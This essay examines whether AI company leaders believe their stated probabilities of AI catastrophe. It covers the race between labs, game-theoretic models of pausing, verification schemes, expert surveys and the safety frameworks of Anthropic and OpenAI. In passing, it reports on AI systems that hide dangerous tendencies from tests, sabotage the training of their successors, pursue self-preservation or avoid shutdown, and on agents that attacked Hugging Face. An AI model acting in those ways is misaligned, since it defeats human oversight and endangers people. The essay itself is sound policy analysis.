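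Amodei says in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. He now wants independent testers to examine every large model and the government to have the power to block the ones that fail. Legislators would probably pay less attention to these proposals if they came from a company without a frontier model.

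Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is the closest thing on record to a test of whether one company's restraint slows the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race began anyway. By Amodei's account, the delay hurt Anthropic commercially. This supports the claim that rivals will release what one company holds back, and it suggests that a careful developer achieves little by setting an example. The test was small, though, since few people outside the field had heard of Anthropic and the public didn't know what it was holding back.

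Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that the company had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, and that it did not wish to advance the rate of capabilities progress. That position is hard to reconcile with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that, in Amodei's words, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A company that sets the pace can't plausibly claim, as one that releases behind its rivals can, that it adds little to the race.

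Rivals' scaling policies are better evidence, but a copied policy lowers the risk only if the company that copied it obeys it when doing so is expensive. The evidence from politics is mixed. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic has used its preference for narrowly targeted rules to oppose bills that were already narrow, including SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about that bill. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. If he is right, frontier companies are using their money and standing to lobby both for and against regulation.

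Each company founded to develop AI more carefully is also another competitor. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he didn't trust Google with the technology. Amodei founded Anthropic because he didn't trust OpenAI, and Musk later founded xAI. Every founder had a reason that sounded responsible, but several companies now compete where there might have been one or two. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competition this fierce could become a race to the bottom, in which companies sacrifice safety for the next product. A newcomer that makes its rivals more careful but also speeds them up could easily do more harm than good. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, notes on the company's 2023 statement, objects that the statement never discusses how Anthropic would affect other labs, or why its founders, funders and staff would resist the enormous incentives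 to accelerate.

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI cannot all be right that their own company is more careful than the other two. Each company could still be doing some safety research that nobody else would have done, but that is a more modest defense, and it doesn't show that the research outweighs the company's contribution to the race.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

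Anthropic gave the need to do safety research on large models as a major reason for its existence. It argued that large models behave differently from small ones, sometimes in ways that appear suddenly, and that some safety methods only work on large models. Many of the most serious problems might not appear until systems are close to human level, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged that a company doing safety research this way could make the danger arrive sooner.

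OpenAI has defended a similar approach, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases gradually stronger models to learn from how people use them and to give society time to adapt. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it, which is a reason to think laboratory testing isn't enough. He hoped that if the sixth model in a series were going to help someone do something terrible, early signs would show up in the fifth.

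That is a sensible way to deal with harms that people survive, such as plane crashes, from which engineers learned to build safer aircraft. But Anthropic has warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until somebody creates very powerful AI. Amodei warned in his January essay that a model could develop dangerous tendencies in training that don't show up in tests or small-scale use. In either case the fifth model could look fine, and if the sixth then killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

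The argument also justifies having powerful models to study, but that doesn't require training the next one as fast as possible. The argument was stronger in 2023, when researchers didn't yet have systems capable of much of the behavior that worried them. Now they do, and a halt to further training would leave those systems available for study. Bostrom argues that safety research goes fastest on the actual system that poses the danger. This supports stopping just before release, which works only if the company will actually stop at that point.

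Anthropic said in 2023 that it would change its mind if AI safety turned out to be unsolvable or nearly so. In the first case, its role would be to sound the alarm. In the second, it might put its efforts into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". Because the signs could be easy to miss, it said it should always act as though it might be in one of these scenarios unless it had enough evidence to rule them out.

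Three and a half years later, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence. This doesn't prove that the problem is close to unsolvable, because Anthropic could lack a plan whether the answer is a year away or doesn't exist. But Anthropic's 2023 rule requires the company to find evidence that the problem is solvable, rather than requiring critics to prove that it isn't.

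In his January essay, Amodei says that governments should take much stronger action only if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than exists today. Harlan Stewart, whom thezvi quotes, says this reverses the burden of proof, because the people who run a dangerous project should have to show that it won't destroy the world. He adds that if only experiments on real systems count as evidence, the only option is always to build more of them.

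### Why worried researchers stay or leave

Individual employees face the same question on a smaller scale. Nanda's reason for staying at Google DeepMind is that his work directly reduces the risk. A safety researcher can defend that claim more easily than a company can, because the company does safety research but also trains the models that make it necessary. If Nanda left, his replacement might be less worried than he is.

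Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic to avoid contributing to its race with OpenAI, and told his followers that neither company was acting responsibly, Axios reports. His pretraining work made models more capable, so he had less reason than Nanda to think that staying would help. But the type of job doesn't fully explain who leaves, since Benton left a safety team. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed.

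Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it. That is a reason not to infer anyone's tolerance for risk merely from their staying at a frontier developer. Salaries and shares also make it easier for employees to believe that their presence helps, as Phuong partly admits when she tells viewers to be suspicious of her.

### The race as a game

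Companies often describe the race as a trap in which they would all like to stop but none can stop first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that America's AI developers were converging on this view in July. Whether they are in such a trap depends on what each company would gain or lose by stopping or continuing, given what the others do.

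Suppose that companies A and B each choose whether to halt or build, and that the companies' main premise, that stopping alone achieves nothing, is true. The risk of catastrophe is then 25% whether one or both build, but it falls to 5% if both halt until safety research catches up. Each company loses one point for every percentage point of risk, and a company that builds gains one point for itself. The numbers are invented and leave out the harm of delaying AI's benefits.

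| | B halts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A: −5, B: −5 | A: −25, B: −24 |
| **A builds** | A: −24, B: −25 | A: −24, B: −24 |

Both companies do best, at −5 each, if both halt. But if A is sure that B will build, A gets −25 by halting and −24 by building, so it builds. B reasons the same way about A, so both can end up at −24.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each player only needs to be assured that the other will cooperate. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma because A has no wish to cheat if B halts, when building would take A from −5 to −24. Halting is the better choice whenever A thinks there is more than a 5% chance that B will halt too, because A risks one point to gain nineteen.

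The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma only if the prize for building alone is worth more than 20 points. If it were 25, a company that kept building while its rival halted would score 0, which beats −5, and each company would build regardless of what the other did. But 20 points is a fifth of everything at stake. If catastrophe means extinction and the gain is a third of the loss, 20 points is equivalent to about 2.2 billion lives. A leader who cared about strangers and believed in a 25% risk would never cheat on a working agreement for profit. Leaders who say they are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore either give other people's lives too little weight or don't believe the odds.

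In a harder case, A is a government that thinks like Bessent and loses another 30 points if it halts while a rival builds, because the rival would dominate the world. A would still prefer a joint halt to a race, but it should now halt only if it is more than 62% confident that B will. If four rivals must all halt and each decides independently, A needs to be about 89% confident that each one will.

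### What verification would change

In an assurance game, a company's best response to seeing its rival halt is to halt too, so verification alone can be enough to get both to stop. Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI company as saying that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. If the statement is sincere, that company believes it is in an assurance game.

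In a prisoner's dilemma, detecting that the other side is cheating doesn't by itself stop the cheating. An agreement would also need penalties, or detection quick enough for the others to resume development before the cheater gets far ahead. In the example with a 25-point prize, the penalties or quick detection would have to take more than 5 points from the cheater's payoff to make cheating unattractive.

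Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and monitoring those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building. Better algorithms could gradually make these limits ineffective, so the proposal also restricts some research, which would be much harder to monitor than chips. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet and warns that monitoring will get harder as chips spread.

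*Coordinated Pausing* describes a smaller scheme that developers could run themselves. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers are told so that they can pause related work while they all work out precautions. One obstacle is competition law, which generally treats rivals who agree to hold back their products as a cartel. A contributor to Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust already discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. Governments could fix this fairly easily by writing an exemption.

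### Whether a company could stop alone

Irving, the former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, thinks the companies overstate the coordination problem and could stop alone. *An easy coordination problem*, a post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, questions more bluntly whether coordination is so hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said that AI poses a huge risk. The post argues that they could talk to each other, and that it isn't obvious why four such resourceful people couldn't arrange a pause if they wanted one. It adds that they could presumably get even the leader of China on the phone.

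The post makes coordination sound too easy. Zuckerberg has pushed back against a slowdown, so the four would have at least one American rival that hadn't agreed. Investors might replace a chief executive who stopped, and Russell believes they would. The Chinese government might not agree either. But the objection shifts the question from whether coordination is hard to whether anyone has seriously tried it, and a leader who puts the odds of catastrophe at 25% ought to have tried very hard.

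Irving's stronger claim, that a company could stop without waiting for the others, seems more plausible because a halt doesn't have to be permanent. A company could stop training new models for three months, keep selling its existing ones, explain why publicly, and start again if nobody followed. In the example above, even a small chance that rivals would follow is enough to justify trying. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a leading company can stop some of its work without a treaty.

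A lone halt would also draw attention, as Coxon's resignation did on an enormous scale even though he was only one researcher. If a frontier developer stopped and said that its work was too dangerous to continue, legislators would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as marketing. Amodei's best reply is that the careful company would lose ground, and with it the influence that makes it useful. That could be true of a halt lasting several years, but the loss from a three-month halt would be fairly small compared with the risk, at least for a company that believes its own estimates.

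### What evidence would settle it

The defense is very hard to disprove because nobody can observe what the total risk would have been without Anthropic or xAI. Defenders can treat rivals' copying a careful developer as evidence of its influence, and their failure to copy it as evidence that the world needs it. Amodei's side-by-side comparison with OpenAI could show that Anthropic behaves better, but it can't settle whether Anthropic lowers the total risk, because a company can behave better than its rivals and still raise that risk by making all of them hurry.

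AI leaders who believe that one company's stopping would not lower the risk also profit from that belief. When Amodei published his January essay, Anthropic was trying to raise money at a valuation of $350 billion, and Futurism observed that he had an enormous financial interest in presenting himself as the solution to the dangers he described. Quartz made a similar point about his calling the trillions of dollars to be made from AI a "trap" when he is helping to lead that gold rush. The belief may still be true, but people should ask for better evidence from those who profit from it than from those with nothing to gain.

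Internal records could help test this view by showing whether OpenAI or Google released a model earlier or later because of something Anthropic did. It would count in a company's favor if rivals adopted its safety methods and this measurably reduced dangerous behavior in their models, or if a law that constrained the whole industry wouldn't have passed without its support. It would count against a company if its entry brought investment into the field that wouldn't have come otherwise. The public evidence so far is mostly favorable, consisting of the scaling policies that other companies copied and the laws that Amodei says Anthropic helped pass. Almost nothing is known about how much each company has sped up the others, which is what the critics care about most.

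The most informative evidence would come from one company stopping on its own for long enough for its rivals to respond. If they sped up to take its customers, the companies' argument that stopping alone would not lower the risk would look much stronger. If they slowed down too, that would show that competition had constrained the companies less than it had seemed.

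## The view that the numbers are not real beliefs

The arguments so far mostly assume that AI leaders believe the odds they state. If Amodei doesn't believe there is a 25% chance of things going very badly, Anthropic's continued work is not evidence that he would accept a 25% risk.

Some people think executives talk about doom to sell products or steer regulators. Others think the figures have no evidence behind them, whatever the motive. An executive could also say "10%" sincerely and never act on it. An executive who exaggerates still has a private estimate, and an observer who learned it could work out his tolerance for risk. But someone who is guessing, or who does not act on the number, may have no such estimate.

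### Whether talk of doom is a business strategy

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives dwell on future catastrophes to distract lawmakers from the harm AI already does and to present themselves as the only people who can control it. Kayser-Bril heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making. He contrasts the AI executives with tobacco executives, who met in New York in 1953 to discuss the evidence against cigarettes and decided to call for more research. Even the nuclear industry, he points out, always played down its catastrophic risks.

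His main evidence comes from 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them kept to it. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

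Musk's conduct does look bad, since he founded xAI in the same year he asked everyone to pause. The rest of the case shows who benefited, which is weak evidence of what anyone intended. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is less likely than executives noticing that the story worked. If the executives were trying to avoid regulation, they partly failed, because the final AI Act imposed duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft had not done.

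LeCun and some other critics suspect a different political motive, that companies want to frighten lawmakers into passing rules so demanding that only established companies can meet them. A company with that aim should support strict rules, whereas one trying to distract lawmakers should oppose them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which is consistent with distraction. Anthropic says it helped pass disclosure laws in three states, which is consistent with trying to shut out competitors but also with sincerely wanting regulation. Since critics can find a bad motive for either kind of lobbying, the lobbying record alone can't show whether the stated odds are real beliefs.

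The simplest version of the charge is that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI, because a system that could take over the world sounds capable of routine work such as a company's accounts. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, thinks such warnings have brought in billions from venture capitalists. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also says there is good reason to believe that at least some of the companies mean what they say. On his account, the warnings make the companies richer whether or not the speakers intend that. He gives no figures to show that investors respond to the warnings, and the companies' fast-growing revenue is a more ordinary reason to invest.

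### Whether the numbers measure anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of AI extinction to a skeptic. They don't accuse anyone of trying to mislead.

One way to justify a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar drivers whose accidents are on record. Using a different but equally sensible set might change the estimate by about 20%, but it would still be good enough for selling insurance. For AI extinction, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

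Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can partly do this for asteroid strikes, because asteroids follow known physics. The physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere also calculated from theory, and found that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air would lose it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. Nobody has a theory of superintelligence that would support such a calculation.

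Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgment, and they disagree widely. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while LeCun thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 experts, the answers within nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%. Shendruk argues that averaging such answers only turns many baseless numbers into one. She has a point, because averaging works when people's errors cancel out, and nobody knows whether they do here.

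Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody can test the claims. She told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so they don't turn into something like religious arguments.

A little arithmetic supports her. Say that one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and that an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. If humanity is still here after ten years, the first person expected that with a probability of 90% and the second with 99.9%. The observer's confidence in the first person should therefore fall from 50% to

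0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%.

Ten years of survival would be little evidence for one estimate over another, even if the two differed by a factor of 100, and no one would be left to check them after an extinction. Shorter-term claims are easier to test, such as Amodei's warning that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

Critics also ask how everyone would die. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN that making a deadly virus requires the right sequence, temperature and environment, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. Soares replied that the details don't matter, since a superintelligence would find methods that people can't imagine. A chess novice can likewise be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. But the novice knows that grandmasters exist and has seen their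 results, while superintelligence has no results to examine.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends studying particular routes to disaster. It describes a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which concluded that AI could not cause extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. A p(doom) that counts only extinction would exclude it, although its causes are far better understood than those of a machine takeover.

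These are good reasons not to treat a p(doom) as a measurement of the danger, but much weaker reasons to think that the speaker doesn't believe it. People often act on guesses, for example when they marry or start a company, and Amodei could be acting on his 25% even if it is worthless as a forecast. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, calls it "wildly irresponsible" to publish such numbers but grants that they can help people compare and update their beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor confine their objection to public policy and say that forecasts may be useful to companies making private decisions.

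### Why experts disagree

If the stated odds didn't reflect real beliefs, people's worry about AI should have little connection to their other opinions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found a considerable connection. Participants rated how far they agreed with nine statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and how well they knew various technical ideas. The survey didn't ask for probabilities.

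The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that development should go faster. Others saw future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. They expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation, and wanted slower development. On a five-point scale, safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.57, and people in industry gave it 3.57. Of all participants, 43% agreed with that statement, but 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth seem to have agreed with both.

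Field suspects that some skeptics don't know the arguments. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would use some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Fear of AI could also be what leads people to read about it. When Field gave participants a short passage to read, either a warning about technology or a neutral news story, their opinions barely changed.

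These results suggest that worry about AI is a fairly stable attitude, and that people who worry more tend to prefer building it more slowly, as we would expect if they believed what they said. But only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. At most about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also belonged to. The results also don't show whether chief executives mean what they say.

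A much larger survey suggests that extinction isn't what most AI researchers worry about. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analyzed 4,260 completed surveys from June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand.

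| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% is about 126 people. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The last four rows add up to 10.4%, but the true share is probably a little lower because one answer could count under up to three headings.

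Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name deepfakes as their greatest worry, because deepfakes are already hurting people. Other surveys have asked for probabilities and found far more concern. The London survey also had a response rate of 7.6%, was only in English, and drew 77% of its participants from universities and research organizations. Participants answered two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

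The survey is still a useful check on Coxon's claim that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone. He may be right if he means the frontier developers, but most AI researchers named other concerns, at least in 2024. Karanam adds that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities, but most people in industry don't work for a frontier developer.

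### Saying 10% without acting on it

Some people who give a p(doom) may mean it and still not act on it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the numbers to a late-night dorm conversation in which one person is "an under 10% guy" and another is over 10%. It links this to venture capitalists, who hear ten groups of young founders make fantastic promises and fund all ten because one might succeed. In that world, people attach odds to everything, and doing so commits them to very little. The article also cautions left-leaning critics against dismissing the warnings about AI as scare tactics.

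Extinction may also be too large and abstract to feel real. A person who would be terrified by their child's cancer diagnosis can calmly discuss the end of humanity, which would kill that child too. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect something like this when they say many executives only half believe their own warnings.

It's hard to say how someone who fully believed in a 10% risk would live, though. Hubinger's estimate, over 10% within ten years, is roughly the chance that a 60-year-old American will die before turning 70. Most 60-year-olds know they could die, and they still go to work and renovate their kitchens. So having children and paying into a pension isn't evidence that an AI researcher doubts the risk. A better test is whether people take the precautions available to them, as a 60-year-old with chest pains would see a doctor. An ordinary researcher can do little alone to reduce the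 risk to humanity, but a chief executive can do much more, so a chief executive's actions are better evidence of belief.

### What suggests that the warnings are sincere

Evidence of sincerity is strong only if an insincere person would probably have behaved differently. In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He had no AI product to advertise, but months later he helped start OpenAI, which presented itself as the safe way to build AI, and a warning could attract staff and donors to it.

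Altman now calls the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low". He has talked less about the danger as he has had more to sell, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if he had been using fear to sell AI. He may have changed his mind, or warnings may have stopped being useful to him once investors needed no persuading. Either way, the 2015 post is poor evidence of what he thinks now, though it is good evidence of what he thought when he wrote it.

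Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as marketing. He gave up his unvested Anthropic shares to leave, and few people would do that for a belief they didn't hold. But it isn't evidence of whether the executives, who have kept their own shares, believe the odds they state.

People are likely to be more honest in private than with reporters. Coxon says that the companies downplay how powerful their systems could become, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He describes executives who sound more frightened in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if they were expressing fear to promote their products. Marcus considers this the most important part of Coxon's account, since Coxon had worked at both companies and could know. Hubinger and Marks have said similar things in public, but both work at Anthropic, so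 their statements don't show what people at OpenAI or xAI believe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the present moment "calls for extreme caution", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, which suggests real concern but doesn't show how much.

The heads of most large technology companies play down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI, Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia has compared AI to a microwave oven. All three companies make money from AI, so if warnings of catastrophe helped sell it, their leaders would have good reason to give them too. This is strong evidence that the industry as a whole does not use such warnings as a sales strategy. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic,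 because a young company that competes on its reputation for safety could gain from fears that would only bring Microsoft unwelcome regulation.

### What suggests that they are not

The warnings of September 2026 came at a convenient time. AI companies were about to sell shares to the public and their products were taking off, as Benthall (2026) observes in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. A company in that position wants its technology to look powerful, but it probably doesn't want its head of alignment science to tell millions of people that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence. Another theory, which Breakthrough Journal reports without endorsing, is that executives call for a slower pace because they want to spend less on a race that nobody can win. Altman and Amodei could have that motive and still be worried.

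Benthall also complains that the warnings are vague. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is:

R = H × E × V.

The exposure is every human life. The speakers name the hazard only as "AI" and don't explain how vulnerable humanity is to it. Benthall asks what outcome could be, in Marks's phrase, "similarly bad" to extinction. Permanent disempowerment is one possible answer, but Marks didn't give it. This vagueness suggests the speakers haven't derived their numbers from a worked-out account of what would happen. It doesn't show that they are lying, since people can fear something they can't describe.

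Continued hiring and fundraising may be the least informative evidence, although they look the most damaging. A cynical executive would do both, and so would a frightened one who thinks the world is safer with his company at the frontier. Coxon himself describes Anthropic's staff as believing that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to CBS News. Whether a company gives up revenue when its own tests suggest danger would be more revealing, because a cynic would have little reason to do that.

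On the whole, the charge that the stated odds are marketing does not describe Anthropic's researchers well. It may describe some chief executives better, but the public evidence about their private views is mostly secondhand.

### If the number only means that nobody knows

Many leaders may say 10% or 25% because they can't rule out a catastrophe and "some chance" sounds evasive. They may not be lying, but the number may not be a considered estimate either. If so, their tolerance for risk can't be calculated precisely, because someone who says 10% might be equally comfortable saying 1% or 50%, and the break-even formula gives very different answers for those numbers.

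Uncertainty of this kind doesn't make the risk smaller, and it can strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose a leader is torn between the two pictures of AI in Field's survey. She gives a one-in-five chance to AI becoming an uncontrollable agent, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, and a four-in-five chance to its remaining a tool, with no risk at all. Her overall risk is 10%. Let success be worth 1 and catastrophe cost 3. Building now is then worth

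0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

If she could first find out which picture is right, she would build only if AI is a tool, and her expected value would be

0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Finding out is therefore worth 0.2, or a fifth of everything she hopes to gain. If catastrophe means extinction, that equals about 550 million lives. If the 10% were instead pure chance, like the roll of a fair ten-sided die, there would be nothing to learn by waiting. In practice, waiting has drawbacks, and research might not settle the question before someone builds the system. But a leader who defends continued building by saying that nobody knows the odds is also giving a reason to learn more first.

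Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't restrict people based on a number that nobody can justify. The same objection applies to the companies, because anyone who treats the danger as negligible is relying on a figure of about 0.01%, which nobody can justify either. If a leader's 10% only means "nobody knows", then by continuing he shows that he is willing to go ahead without knowing how large the risk is, not that he would accept a 10% risk.

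## When the companies do stop: written limits and the pauses of 2026

A leader who keeps building AI at a 25% risk of catastrophe may still have a limit at which he would stop. Several frontier developers have published something like this limit in safety frameworks, which are written rules that specify which dangers require safeguards, delay or a halt. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work, so we can compare the rules with what the companies did.

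### What the written limits measure

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds, and none sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and a developer whose model reaches it is supposed to have certain safeguards in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, and the other covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons as harmful as COVID-19. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could commit serious sabotage, for example by interfering with the training of their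 successors. The fourth covers AI that automates research, especially AI research.

Anthropic would regard the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if AI normally advances ninefold in a year, it would have to advance 81-fold. These numbers measure how fast AI is improving and don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

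To get from a capability to a probability of catastrophe, a developer would have to multiply three things:

chance that the model has the capability × chance that someone, or the model itself, then uses it to attempt a catastrophe × chance that the safeguards fail.

Capability thresholds deal with the first of these. For the rest, the frameworks call for persuasive evidence but don't define how persuasive it must be. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't commit sabotage leading to "substantially higher odds" of a global catastrophe, but an increase of one percentage point might or might not count as substantial.

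OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and OpenAI promises to meet the same standard during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's top leadership makes the final decision. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the framework mostly leaves out how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

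OpenAI can release a model even at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, identified Astra as the company's first model at that level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released after rating it High for AI self-improvement, in November. OpenAI therefore has to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, but it has to stop only if those safeguards aren't ready.

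The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a limit. Companies that sign its safety chapter must explain in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, define measurable tiers of risk, and not proceed with a model that fails the test. But each company writes its own criteria. The tiers must be based on what models can do, and estimates of probability are optional.

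A good reason to prefer capability thresholds to limits on the probability of extinction is that companies can test for capabilities, such as finding security flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a figure for the chance of extinction, and a limit of one in a million would be useless if developers had to invent the estimate they compared with it.

A company that leaves out the number still has to judge how much risk to accept. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They must have some idea of how much risk is too much, but they don't have to publish it.

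A company could also follow its framework faithfully while the total risk grew large. Suppose that it makes 20 safety arguments over several years and is 99% sure of each. If the arguments are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

A wrong argument won't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, because it's possible that nobody will exploit the weakness and other defenses may hold. Still, a leader could put the overall odds at 10% to 25% and sincerely regard each step as well supported.

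### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's limit used to be firmer. Its first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

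Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Its reason is the race argument that careless rivals would set the pace if it paused alone. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

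Anthropic's policy has shifted roughly from limiting total risk to limiting added risk. Under the old policy, the company had to make its own models acceptably safe whatever anyone else did. Now it can go ahead when industry-wide risk is high, if it argues that its own models add relatively little. It then has to describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

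Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

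The promise to match careful competitors suits an assurance game, in which each company would stop if it trusted the others to stop. But the promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, but any company can do that without a written policy.

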